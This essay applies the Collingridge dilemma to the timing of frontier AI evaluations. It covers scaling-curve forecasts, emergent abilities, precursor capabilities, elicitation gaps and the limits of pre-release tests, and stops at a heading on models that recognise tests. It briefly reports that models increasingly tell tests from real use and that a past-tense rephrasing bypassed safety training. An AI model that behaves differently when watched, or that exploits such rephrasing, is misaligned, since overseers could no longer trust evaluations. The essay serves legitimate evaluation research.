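# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of AI evaluations

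## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how does it apply to testing AI?

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the dilemma now named after him in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The argument is now a standard reference point in technology assessment, the field that tries to work out the effects of new technologies early enough for governments to act on them.

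Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to evaluate each large model, meaning when to run structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. Before training, there is almost nothing to test, but the developer can still change the plan at little cost. After training, the developer can test the model itself, but the money is already spent and customers may be waiting. This looks like a small, practical version of the Collingridge dilemma, but whether it is one depends on exactly what Collingridge claimed and what he was writing about.

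### What Collingridge claimed

Collingridge argued, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. During the early stages, Collingridge wrote on page 19 of the book, "not enough can be known" about the harmful social consequences to warrant control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Writers on the subject often call the first half of this the information problem and the second the power problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that researchers on responsible innovation often cite the passage but engage much less with the arguments around it.

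Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908, as Croy retells it, people could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the dependence on a finite fuel or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were well known, but the car was hard to change because roads, jobs and the layout of towns had grown up around it.

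People did look for harms at the time. Hansard (1905), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that in July 1905 a member of parliament asked whether a royal commission on motor cars could consider cottagers who suffered from the dust of passing traffic, and the minister said it could. That October, the trade magazine Commercial Motor, in *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), printed extracts from a list of topics by an Automobile Club officer, who attributed the feeling against the motor car chiefly to dust. Dust was a real nuisance, but it is not among the effects that Croy lists from Collingridge's example. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson dates the discovery of smog from car exhaust to the 1950s, when Arie Haagen-Smit traced it in Los Angeles. The information problem is therefore more than a lack of inquiry, because even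 a sincere and competent early inquiry starts from the harms people can already see and can measure the wrong thing.

### Entrenchment, control cost and corrigibility

A mature technology is hard to change because it is entrenched, meaning that other systems, firms and habits have adjusted to it and altering it disrupts them too. Croy describes this as growing interdependence, where changing one developed technology means changing many others. Entrenchment raises what Collingridge called the control cost, which he defined as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision (p. 33, according to Genus and Stirling). If a city has laid out its suburbs for drivers, the control cost of deciding against cars includes the cost of adapting those suburbs.

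In Collingridge's sense, a decision is corrigible when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and when the mistake does only a little damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply. AI safety researchers use the same word for a system that accepts correction from its operators. Testing helps people discover a mistake but doesn't help them undo the damage, so a developer with excellent tests and no way to withdraw a model has not made a corrigible decision.

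Croy quotes a passage where Collingridge writes that one usually has to pay for corrigibility with "high control costs". This reverses the page 33 definition, under which a mistake that is easy to correct has a low control cost. Collingridge probably meant the cost of staying flexible, which comes in advance and includes monitoring, spare options and a slower start. For an AI developer, this is the cost of building the means to switch a model off. "Control cost" is a better name for the cost of actually switching it off, which a developer can often keep low by spending more in advance.

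Croy also doubts that the dilemma is as strict as it sounds. He restates it as an either/or (a technology is early and nobody knows what to change, or it is late and change is too hard) and then denies that these are the only possibilities. He thinks people can predict some things about most technologies with some reliability. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, also concludes that it is not a dilemma. This seems right, and it matters for AI, because a new language model is more like the electric car of 1990 than the car of 1908. Its developer has built several predecessors and knows a good deal about them. There is still a trade-off, since knowledge tends to rise over time while ease of change tends to fall, and the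 interesting question is how fast each of them changes.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, goes through roughly the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The developer settles the size of the model, the data and the computing budget | Only earlier and smaller models, from which it extrapolates to the planned one |
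| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection | Whether prediction error falls as forecast |
| Checkpoints | The developer saves copies of the model as training goes on | The raw abilities of a copy, often after a little extra training so that it follows instructions |
| Post-training | Further training turns the raw model into an assistant or an agent that uses tools | Ability on whole tasks, tendencies, and the strength of safeguards |
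| Internal use | Staff put the model to work before, or without, a public release | Its conduct on real work, through logs |
| Release | Outsiders get access through a product, a programming interface or a download of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | The finished model just beforehand; afterwards, how people use and misuse it |
| Updates | The developer retrains the model, adds tools or changes safeguards | Whether earlier results still hold |
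| Retirement | The developer withdraws the version | Which users and products depended on it |

The rows overlap. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and internal use can begin while post-training is still running.

An early test evaluates a smaller or unfinished model before the developer has spent most of the training money. A pre-release test examines the finished or nearly finished model before outsiders can use it. Post-release evidence comes from monitoring, incidents and repeated tests after outsiders gain access. Pre-release tests and post-release evidence both count as late.

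Knowledge rises in jumps along this sequence. The first comes when a checkpoint is good enough to be worth testing, the second after post-training, and the third when people outside the company start using the model in ways nobody there had thought of. The jump after post-training has probably been getting bigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it produces an answer. More of what a model can do therefore appears after the checkpoint test.

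Control cost also rises in jumps. Dropping a plan loses little. Holding back a finished model means giving up whatever the developer would have earned or learned from it. Withdrawing a released model also disrupts the people who built on it, and if the developer has published the weights, there is no real remedy, because other people have copies. The money already spent on training isn't part of the control cost, since no remedy can recover it. It is still a reason to test early, because a developer that finds a problem during planning hasn't yet spent that money. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's advice to prefer options with low fixed costs when control costs are unknown, because a mistake then wastes less.

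Pressure on decision-makers, as well as time, can separate knowledge from control. Alongside Collingridge, Parson discusses an argument about fisheries by the ecologist Donald Ludwig and colleagues. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure pushes people to resolve that uncertainty in favour of more fishing. If an ambiguous test result arrives a week before a launch date, people could easily resolve it in favour of launching. Late tests would then lose some of their advantage, because although the evidence is better, the people reading it have more reason to interpret it generously.

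### A version, a line of models, an industry

Collingridge wrote about technologies, and an AI model is not quite a technology in his sense. Someone who talks about controlling AI could mean at least three different things, and the dilemma fits some of them better than others.

For a single version of a model, the information problem is real at the planning stage but shrinks quickly, because the developer can examine the model itself long before the public sees it. The power problem is weak while the model stays on the company's own computers, because the company can delay its release, retrain it or delete it. The power problem grows after release and becomes severe if the weights are published, but a version served from the company's computers is often soon replaced by a newer one.

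A developer's line of models is different, because both knowledge and commitments build up from one version to the next. The developer learns something about the next version from each one. When a version is retired, its customers move to the next one and bring their habits and software with them. Later models also use the same data centres, and Bengio and colleagues put the announced investment at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can therefore retire any particular model fairly easily and still find it very hard to stop making models.

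Collingridge's argument applies most directly to the AI industry as a whole. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people adopted them faster than the personal computer. No single firm can reverse this adoption. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge saw competition between firms or states as a separate obstacle to control, because it narrows the options that anyone seriously considers. The industry's effects on work, politics and how people learn are the kind of consequences he had in mind, and no test of a single model before release will measure them.

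The analogy is limited because Collingridge's information problem concerned harmful social consequences, while an evaluation mostly measures abilities and tendencies. Tests can therefore address only part of the problem early. A test might show that a model can write working malware, but not how many criminals will use it, against whom, or how well the defences will hold.

### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

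In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. Each looks different when the technology is an AI model.

The dilemma rests on the assumption that innovation runs in a line from science to market, so that "early" and "late" have definite meanings. Liebert and Schmidt object that this linear model leaves out feedback, and that Collingridge was never very specific about the two words. AI development involves a good deal of feedback, since companies use what they learn from users of one model to train the next. The timing words are also ambiguous for AI. A test in the week before release is late for the company, because the training budget has largely been spent, but early for society, because nobody outside has used the model yet. Much discussion of "early" evaluation ignores this ambiguity, so two people can agree on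 the word while meaning stages that are months apart.

As for knowledge, they take Collingridge to assume that an observer stands outside the technology and tries to predict its consequences as facts. They think people can also examine the intentions behind research and its potential today, without waiting for its effects, because much modern research has a purpose from the start (this is roughly what they mean by "technoscience"). This only partly applies to AI. Evaluations do examine a model's potential, but the intentions behind a general-purpose model are much less informative than those behind a pesticide, because the model is meant to do more or less anything.

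Liebert and Schmidt argue that, in the dilemma as usually framed, outside actors such as politicians try to steer a process in which the researchers themselves do not count as participants. In AI, the developer holds most of the early knowledge and power, and governments have less of both. The dilemma can therefore apply to one party and not another. A company that tests its own checkpoints and is willing to stop may largely escape it for that model, while a regulator who first hears of the model on release day faces it in full.

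Liebert and Schmidt do not expect the dilemma to go away altogether, but they reject the pessimistic view it can encourage, that societies cannot deliberately shape technology at all.

### Risks that people did control

The history of regulation also gives reason to doubt this pessimism. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation to find out why some risks were controlled despite the dilemma. He separated the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control, and found that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

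In the easiest cases, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new industrial process may be hard to understand, but scientists already know how to track the chemicals it emits. Regulators were often late (millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up), but they did catch up.

Nuclear power is the more surprising case, since Parson reports that Collingridge thought it showed the dilemma most strongly. Its risks are hard to learn about because reactors are complicated and severe accidents are rare. Yet Parson considers civilian nuclear power a success in risk management. He puts projected radiation deaths among the public at zero for Three Mile Island and about zero for Fukushima, though the evacuation at Fukushima killed roughly fifty people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and some 4,000 early cancer deaths were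 projected. By comparison, he cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. He attributes nuclear power's success to precautions built into the system. Engineers add redundant layers of safety, a small number of competent organisations run the plants, and almost nobody disputes the need for strict control. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge a risk of rare catastrophes, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved.

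Parson adds a group of cases in which the danger came from research itself, such as the first experiments in recombining DNA in the 1970s. People knew least about the risks in these cases but had the most control over the work, because public agencies funded much of it and the scientists formed small communities that could agree to a moratorium. The DNA research went ahead under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. Parson acknowledges that this could be due to good management or luck.

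There are three kinds of hard cases. In some, scientists must first discover how the harm happens, as they did with the damage certain refrigerants do to the ozone layer. In others, the harm depends mostly on how people respond, as with smartphones. In the third kind, a single name covers a loose collection of activities, and Parson mentions artificial intelligence as an example. A law that uses such a name to define what it covers will include harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and people can get around it with small technical changes.

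This description of the industry seems accurate, and AI also has much of the smartphone problem, because a general capability has so many possible uses. But a single unreleased model resembles the DNA experiments more than it resembles AI as a whole. It is held by one organisation, relatively few people have access to it, and those in charge can halt work on it. The comparison fails on funding, because public funders had leverage over the biologists that they do not have over a private company.

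Embedded precaution exists only partly in AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. As in a reactor, these precautions compensated for a lack of knowledge. But Bengio and colleagues also find that most such measures remain voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some of them into law, whereas nuclear operators are required to take precautions. Familiarity with how harm occurs helps up to a point, since scientists understand how a pathogen does harm but know much less about how much a model increases a novice's chances of making one.

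### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which is the closest official restatement of Collingridge's dilemma. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

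The wording is close to Collingridge's, but in his version the technology becomes entrenched. In this version, the half about acting early concerns entrenched policy, because agencies and compliance departments form around a bad rule and it then becomes hard to repeal. The risk of acting early is therefore being stuck with the wrong rule, whereas for Collingridge it was acting without justification.

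Choosing when to test AI is a different decision from choosing when to regulate it, because tests produce the evidence that rules depend on. Running an evaluation during planning or at a checkpoint commits nobody to much, and the developer can run a better one next month, so there is mostly no need to fear locking in a mistake. Early tests can still reassure people falsely if the finished model has abilities that the smaller or unfinished one gave no sign of. Late tests have problems too, and Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The timing of tests also affects regulation, since a government can hardly act on evidence that no developer has gathered yet, and a rule that requires tests only at release determines how early that evidence will exist. But the case for testing early is narrower than the case for regulating early, because it depends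 on how well results from the unfinished model predict the finished one.

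## How much does an early test say about the finished model?

An early test uses either smaller models trained by the same methods or checkpoints of the large model. In both cases, the developer fits a curve to scores at low levels of computation and extends it to estimate the score at a much higher level.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

The horizontal axis is usually effective compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, adjusted for better algorithms. (If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a developer that uses it counts its effective compute as doubled.) The vertical axis is the score on some evaluation, such as the share of hacking exercises that the model solves. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so forecasters often use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. The logit function, logit(s)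 = ln(s / (1 − s)), turns this S into a straight line:

logit(score) = a + b·log10(compute)

Here a sets the height of the line, and b is how much the logit rises each time compute grows tenfold.

In an invented example, a developer plans a training run of 10^26.5 operations, or about 3 × 10^26. It has already trained a model with 10^25 operations, which scored 5%, and another with 10^25.5, which scored 9%. The logit of 5% is −2.94 and the logit of 9% is −2.31, so the logit rose by 0.63 over half a power of ten, which makes b about 1.26 per power of ten. The planned run uses ten times as many operations as the larger of these models, so its logit should be −2.31 + 1.26 = −1.05, which corresponds to a score of about 26%.

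Small changes in the 9% score make a big difference:

| Score at 10^25.5 | Slope b | Forecast at 10^26.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 0.72 | about 13% |
| 9% | 1.26 | about 26% |
| 11% | 1.71 | about 40% |

If the evaluation has 200 tasks, chance alone will often move a score of 9% by two percentage points in either direction, which is one standard error. A developer could therefore do everything properly and still get any forecast in the table. Small errors matter this much because the forecast extrapolates far beyond the two measurements. The forecast logit equals three times the later logit minus twice the earlier one, so an error in the later logit is tripled.

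Using more tasks and more models would reduce the noise, and so would testing closer to the planned size. Testing a checkpoint at 10^26 operations instead of the model at 10^25.5 lowers the weight on the later score from 3 to 1.5. But by then the developer has used almost a third of the training compute, which early testing was meant to avoid.

Adding more tasks also couldn't reveal that the logistic shape was wrong, because any curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through the example's two points. Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether abilities follow a smooth curve at all.

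### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On the tasks they had in mind, models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and then did much better. If dangerous abilities behave like this, the early test in the example above would have given 0% twice, and the developer would have forecast 0% for the large model.

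Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, in a paper that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, that the choice of metric might create the sudden jumps. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten words long and the model gets each word right with the same independent probability. When that probability is 0.6, the whole answer is right 0.6% of the time. This rises to 11% at 0.8 and 35% at 0.9. The model's accuracy on each word has risen steadily, but the graph of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that when researchers plot a smoother quantity, such as the probability that the model assigns to the right words, many of the jumps turn into predictable curves.

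This was a good point, and evaluators can act on it by recording the smooth quantity as well as the pass rate. The safety concern remains, because a person who wants working malware needs all of it to work. An evaluator who forecasts the smooth quantity still has to convert it into a rate of complete successes, and in the steep part of the curve a small error in the forecast becomes a large error in that rate.

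Some jumps also remain after the change of metric. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discontinuities remain when researchers train several models of the same size from different random starting points, because some of the models learn a task and others don't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in Pythia, a family of small open models with many public checkpoints. The study used sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text.

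Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between random starts. The probability of the correct answer, a smooth measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model draws on) changed from a vague pattern to a precise one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too.

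These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are very simple, so the result may not carry over to something like planning a cyberattack. But it does suggest that forecasts of broad benchmark scores should be more reliable than forecasts of one particular ability. A benchmark with hundreds of varied tasks averages over many separate jumps, so its score can rise smoothly even if every individual skill appears abruptly. A dangerous ability may well be one of those individual skills, which would make it harder to forecast.

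### How accurate are recent forecasts?

Results since 2025 are mixed, and the differences between studies mostly come from what the researchers tried to predict and how far ahead.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend, or were too noisy to use. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up. On one commonsense quiz, scores went up and down in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. One difference was that the first group offered the models fewer answer choices.

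Part of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training). The small models were very sensitive to these settings. With 4 or 16 combinations tried at each size, no regular relationship between size and loss was visible, and it took 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Small models take little enough compute that a developer can run this many combinations.

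The curves fit the small models well, but their extrapolations were accurate across only about one order of magnitude. When the researchers estimated the same curve several times from independent samples of runs, the estimates agreed near the data and diverged farther away. They also warn that loss is a good guide to ability only while the training data stay the same. Developers presumably change their data between model generations, so this seriously limits the use of small models to predict a new frontier model.

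Checkpoints avoid that difficulty because the early and late versions belong to the same training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result of this kind. The researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about eighteen times as many. They gave the model solutions written by experts and measured how closely its word-by-word predictions matched the text. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step, so this measure starts to improve before the pass rate does.

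| What the forecast used | Average error on ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement with expert solutions | 2.4 percentage points |
| Training compute | 5.5 points |
| Pretraining loss | 5.9 points |

The accuracy of both methods varied a lot between benchmarks. The expert-solution method was almost exact on one benchmark where a forecast from compute missed by more than ten points, but it missed by seven points on another where the compute forecast was almost exact. A developer wouldn't know in advance which method would be more accurate. Still, an error of a few points at under 6% of the training run is impressive, and much smaller than the invented example above would suggest. But all of these results come from a single, fairly small model and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers did not try to predict final accuracy on hard reasoning problems or on tasks where a model acts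 as an agent, and most of the worrying abilities involve problems or tasks like these.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used trends across many released models to try to forecast agents' performance. They first back-tested six methods by fitting curves to older models' results and checking them against newer ones. Across 38 models and six benchmarks, typical errors ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points. The most accurate methods used a model's release date rather than its training compute, probably because the date also reflects progress in algorithms.

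They then predicted scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, they forecast 54% for agents with simple tools and 87% for the best agents. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The software forecast has become hard to grade. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. A forecast can therefore turn out right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the models' ability.

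Another weakness of industry-wide trends is that they describe whichever model is best at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and finds that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It also cautions that slower growth in computing power could slow the rise. Even if the trend holds, a company can't use it to predict whether its own next model will be ahead of the line or behind it.

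People outside the companies may have only trends to forecast from. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data available for such forecasts, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including every closed 2026 release it examined. A company can plot the trend for its own models from its records, but a regulator usually can't.

### Abilities that appear after the early test

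Most of these curves describe a model that has only been through pretraining. Post-training, tools and more computation at run time can each raise the finished model's performance above the forecast. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability in these ways.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for roughly 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, and fitted a logistic curve to it. On four of the benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still described the models of the next, and the share of newer models above the curve was within two percentage points of what was expected. The later periods were only about three months long, so this was a fairly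 easy test. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

They also compared raw pretrained models with this curve. The raw models were already close to it on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following detailed instructions. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone planning an early test, because it indicates where a raw checkpoint's results will be misleading. A checkpoint that scores poorly on chemistry knowledge will probably still do so as a finished assistant, but one that scores poorly on reasoning may end up scoring well. Hacking and long research projects seem closer to mathematics than to knowledge tests, though none of these studies tested that directly.

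The same researchers estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge. Post-training doesn't explain all of this improvement, because developers also improved pretraining, and some may have trained on similar questions. But a developer that relied on an old curve based on size would have badly underestimated later models' mathematics scores.

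Tools can affect a model's test results as much as training does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a test of whether a model can exploit a common kind of memory error in software. The model succeeded 5% of the time in the original evaluation. With better tools from Google's Project Naptime, it succeeded 71% of the time on a first attempt and 100% with several attempts. This gap is close to a worst case, since the original testers had put little effort into elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues report a more ordinary gap. They got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public system using the same model reached 62.2%.

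The newest figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested it on a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation used two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. So in 2026 there is still a large gap between ordinary and expert use of the same model, at least on some tasks.

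A model can use more computation at run time by reasoning for longer or by trying again. If a model solves a task 26% of the time, and its user can tell when it has succeeded, ten independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The actual gain is smaller because real attempts aren't independent, and a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. But an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked and can usually make ten attempts. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for repeated attempts and said that their forecasts might be too low as a result.

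A developer can include these gains in the forecast by treating them as extra effective compute. In the invented example, if post-training and tools together help as much as another tenfold increase in compute, the logit rises by a further 1.26 and the forecast goes from 26% to about 55%. The right factor is hard to choose. An estimate from the previous generation will be too low if techniques have improved since. The developer could instead run a quick version of post-training on the checkpoint and test it with good tools, which takes more work but replaces some of the guessing.

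Nearly all the errors at this stage lead early tests to underestimate the finished model, so a high score is much more informative than a low one. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that an evaluation can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the finished model almost certainly will be able to as well, unless the developer intervenes.

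### Looking for a warning ability

Developers have a partial answer to this, which is to look for something easier than the ability they are afraid of. A precursor capability is a weaker ability that they expect to appear first, so that its appearance serves as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the procedure that they found behind the safety plans of the main developers:

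1. Work out how future AI systems could cause harm.
2. Decide which abilities a model would have to acquire before it could cause that harm.
3. Design test tasks for these precursor abilities.
4. Try to get the current model to do the tasks.
5. If it can, stop development or release until sufficient precautions are in place.

If a model can't do the test tasks, the developer concludes that it can safely train a somewhat larger model before testing again. This conclusion holds only if models become able to do the tasks some way before they gain the dangerous ability, and if the developer tests often enough to notice in time. It doesn't require an accurate forecast of any score.

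How far apart a precursor and the dangerous ability must be for an early test to give warning in time depends on how often the developer tests and how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. Suppose the precursor appears at effective compute P and the dangerous ability at D, and the developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of k. If the precursor appears just after a test, the developer doesn't find it until compute reaches k × P. If the testers also draw out less than a skilled user would, by an amount equivalent to a factor of e in compute, the warning comes in time only if D/P is greater than k × e. With tests at every fourfold increase and a threefold shortfall in elicitation, the dangerous ability would have to need more than twelve times as much effective compute as the precursor. The gap has to be wider still if training continues while staff study the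 results and build safeguards.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify assuming a gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous one. There is no method for predicting the gap's size. The two abilities could also arrive together, because both depend on some third thing that the model learns, or because someone finds a better way of using models that improves both at once. A model may also not need the precursor, and could reach the dangerous result by a route the testers didn't think of. They note that developers would need a record of successful forecasts to be confident, and that there may be few generations of models in which to build one.

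They concede that some orderings are predictable. For example, a model will presumably be able to write simple programs before complicated ones with hidden back doors. They also want the assumption "rigorously justified" before anyone uses it to argue that a system is safe. A developer deciding whether to pay for one more test can use a less strict standard and act on a probability. It could also estimate the gap from its own records, by checking how much more effective compute its earlier models needed to acquire the hard version of a skill than the easy one. This would not guarantee anything about the next skill, but it would be better than assuming a gap.

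There is some direct evidence that useful precursors exist, though only in very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested checkpoints from five sets of Pythia models for the ability to copy a repeated random sequence. It also measured attention to the previous word, an internal pattern that earlier research had identified as a building block of this ability. After training on about 1.07 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the models could still barely copy, but the building block had already reached about ten times its starting level. The ability to copy jumped at the next stage, about 2.1 billion tokens. An alarm based on the building block never went off after the jump. In four of the five sets, it went off earlier than the best alarm the researchers could construct from the models' loss with hindsight.

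This is encouraging, but it was an easy case. The researchers knew what to look for because others had already worked out how the finished ability works, and nobody has done the same for the ability to design a pathogen. The last stage before the jump also covered only about a doubling of the training data, which would be too little warning for the developer in the example above, who needed a factor of twelve. Each set of models came from a single training run. Baherwani and colleagues used ten random starts at each size and found that the same ability could appear at quite different times, so the gap in one run is only a rough guide to the gap in the next.

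The mathematics results from Zhang and colleagues are less encouraging for the assumption. A buffer measured in training operations protects a developer only against improvements that come from more training operations. If the best small models can go from almost no success to almost complete success without growing, better methods can use up much of the buffer. Careful safety plans therefore count effective compute, but to count it properly a developer must know how much compute each new method is worth, which it often learns only by testing the improved model.

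The length of the gap in calendar time also matters, because people need time to build safeguards. On ARC-AGI-3, a low score went out of date within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. (The March version listed 0.37%, for a Google model.) Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison.

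These are different models, and the last comes from a different company, so the scores are not points on one scaling curve. Solving puzzles is not a dangerous ability either. But the example shows how little anyone can learn from a score near zero. On the logit scale, the difference between 0.25% and 0.50% is slightly larger than the difference between 5% and 9%. It would matter just as much to a forecast, but no benchmark of ordinary size could measure it reliably. A developer that gets a result like this can't fit a useful curve. It would do better to switch to an easier test, on which its current models score between 10% and 90%, so that it could forecast improvement.

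## Do late tests give the clear answers that the dilemma assumes?

The Collingridge dilemma assumes that people who wait will learn what they need to know. This was true of cars, although it took decades. A late test of an AI model has an advantage over an early one, because the developer can test the model with its post-training and tools instead of estimating what they will add. But late tests also have weaknesses, and several of these get worse as models become more capable.

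### When models failed the tests

For a few years pre-release tests gave fairly clear answers, because the models did badly on them. Lawrence Chan, who worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explained the reasoning in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025. He said that companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify a release, since a model that can't do well on a biology quiz could hardly help someone make a bioweapon.

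This argument works only while scores stay low. Lab-Bench, a set of tests on practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts reached with internet access. A passing score removes the reassurance that a failure would have given, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes much more than the test measures. With early tests, by contrast, the developer learns more from a high score than from a low one.

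Once models pass the tests, Chan said, companies have to argue that a closely watched model can't do dangerous things. Evaluators then have to test the safeguards and the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Tendencies are harder to test because they can change with the circumstances, and a test reproduces only some of those circumstances.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between a model's performance on tests before release and its usefulness or risk in practice. Part of the gap comes from poor tests. For example, many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer correctly through shortcuts that inflate their scores.

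Even a well-made benchmark can miss how a model behaves in use. One study in their review found that language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a developer comparing scores would have had no reason to avoid the warm versions. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers.

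Bengio and colleagues take the warmth study to imply that some harms appear only after release. That seems slightly too strong for this example, since researchers found the errors by studying the models, and a developer could have done the same before release. Knowing what to look for is hard, though, because people use a general-purpose model in more ways than its testers can list, and small changes in wording can matter. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

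The far larger number of conversations in real use makes this worse. Suppose testers hold 3,000 varied conversations with a model and see no serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 10,000 serious failures daily. The limit holds only if the test conversations were a fair sample of the real ones.

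### Models that recognise a test

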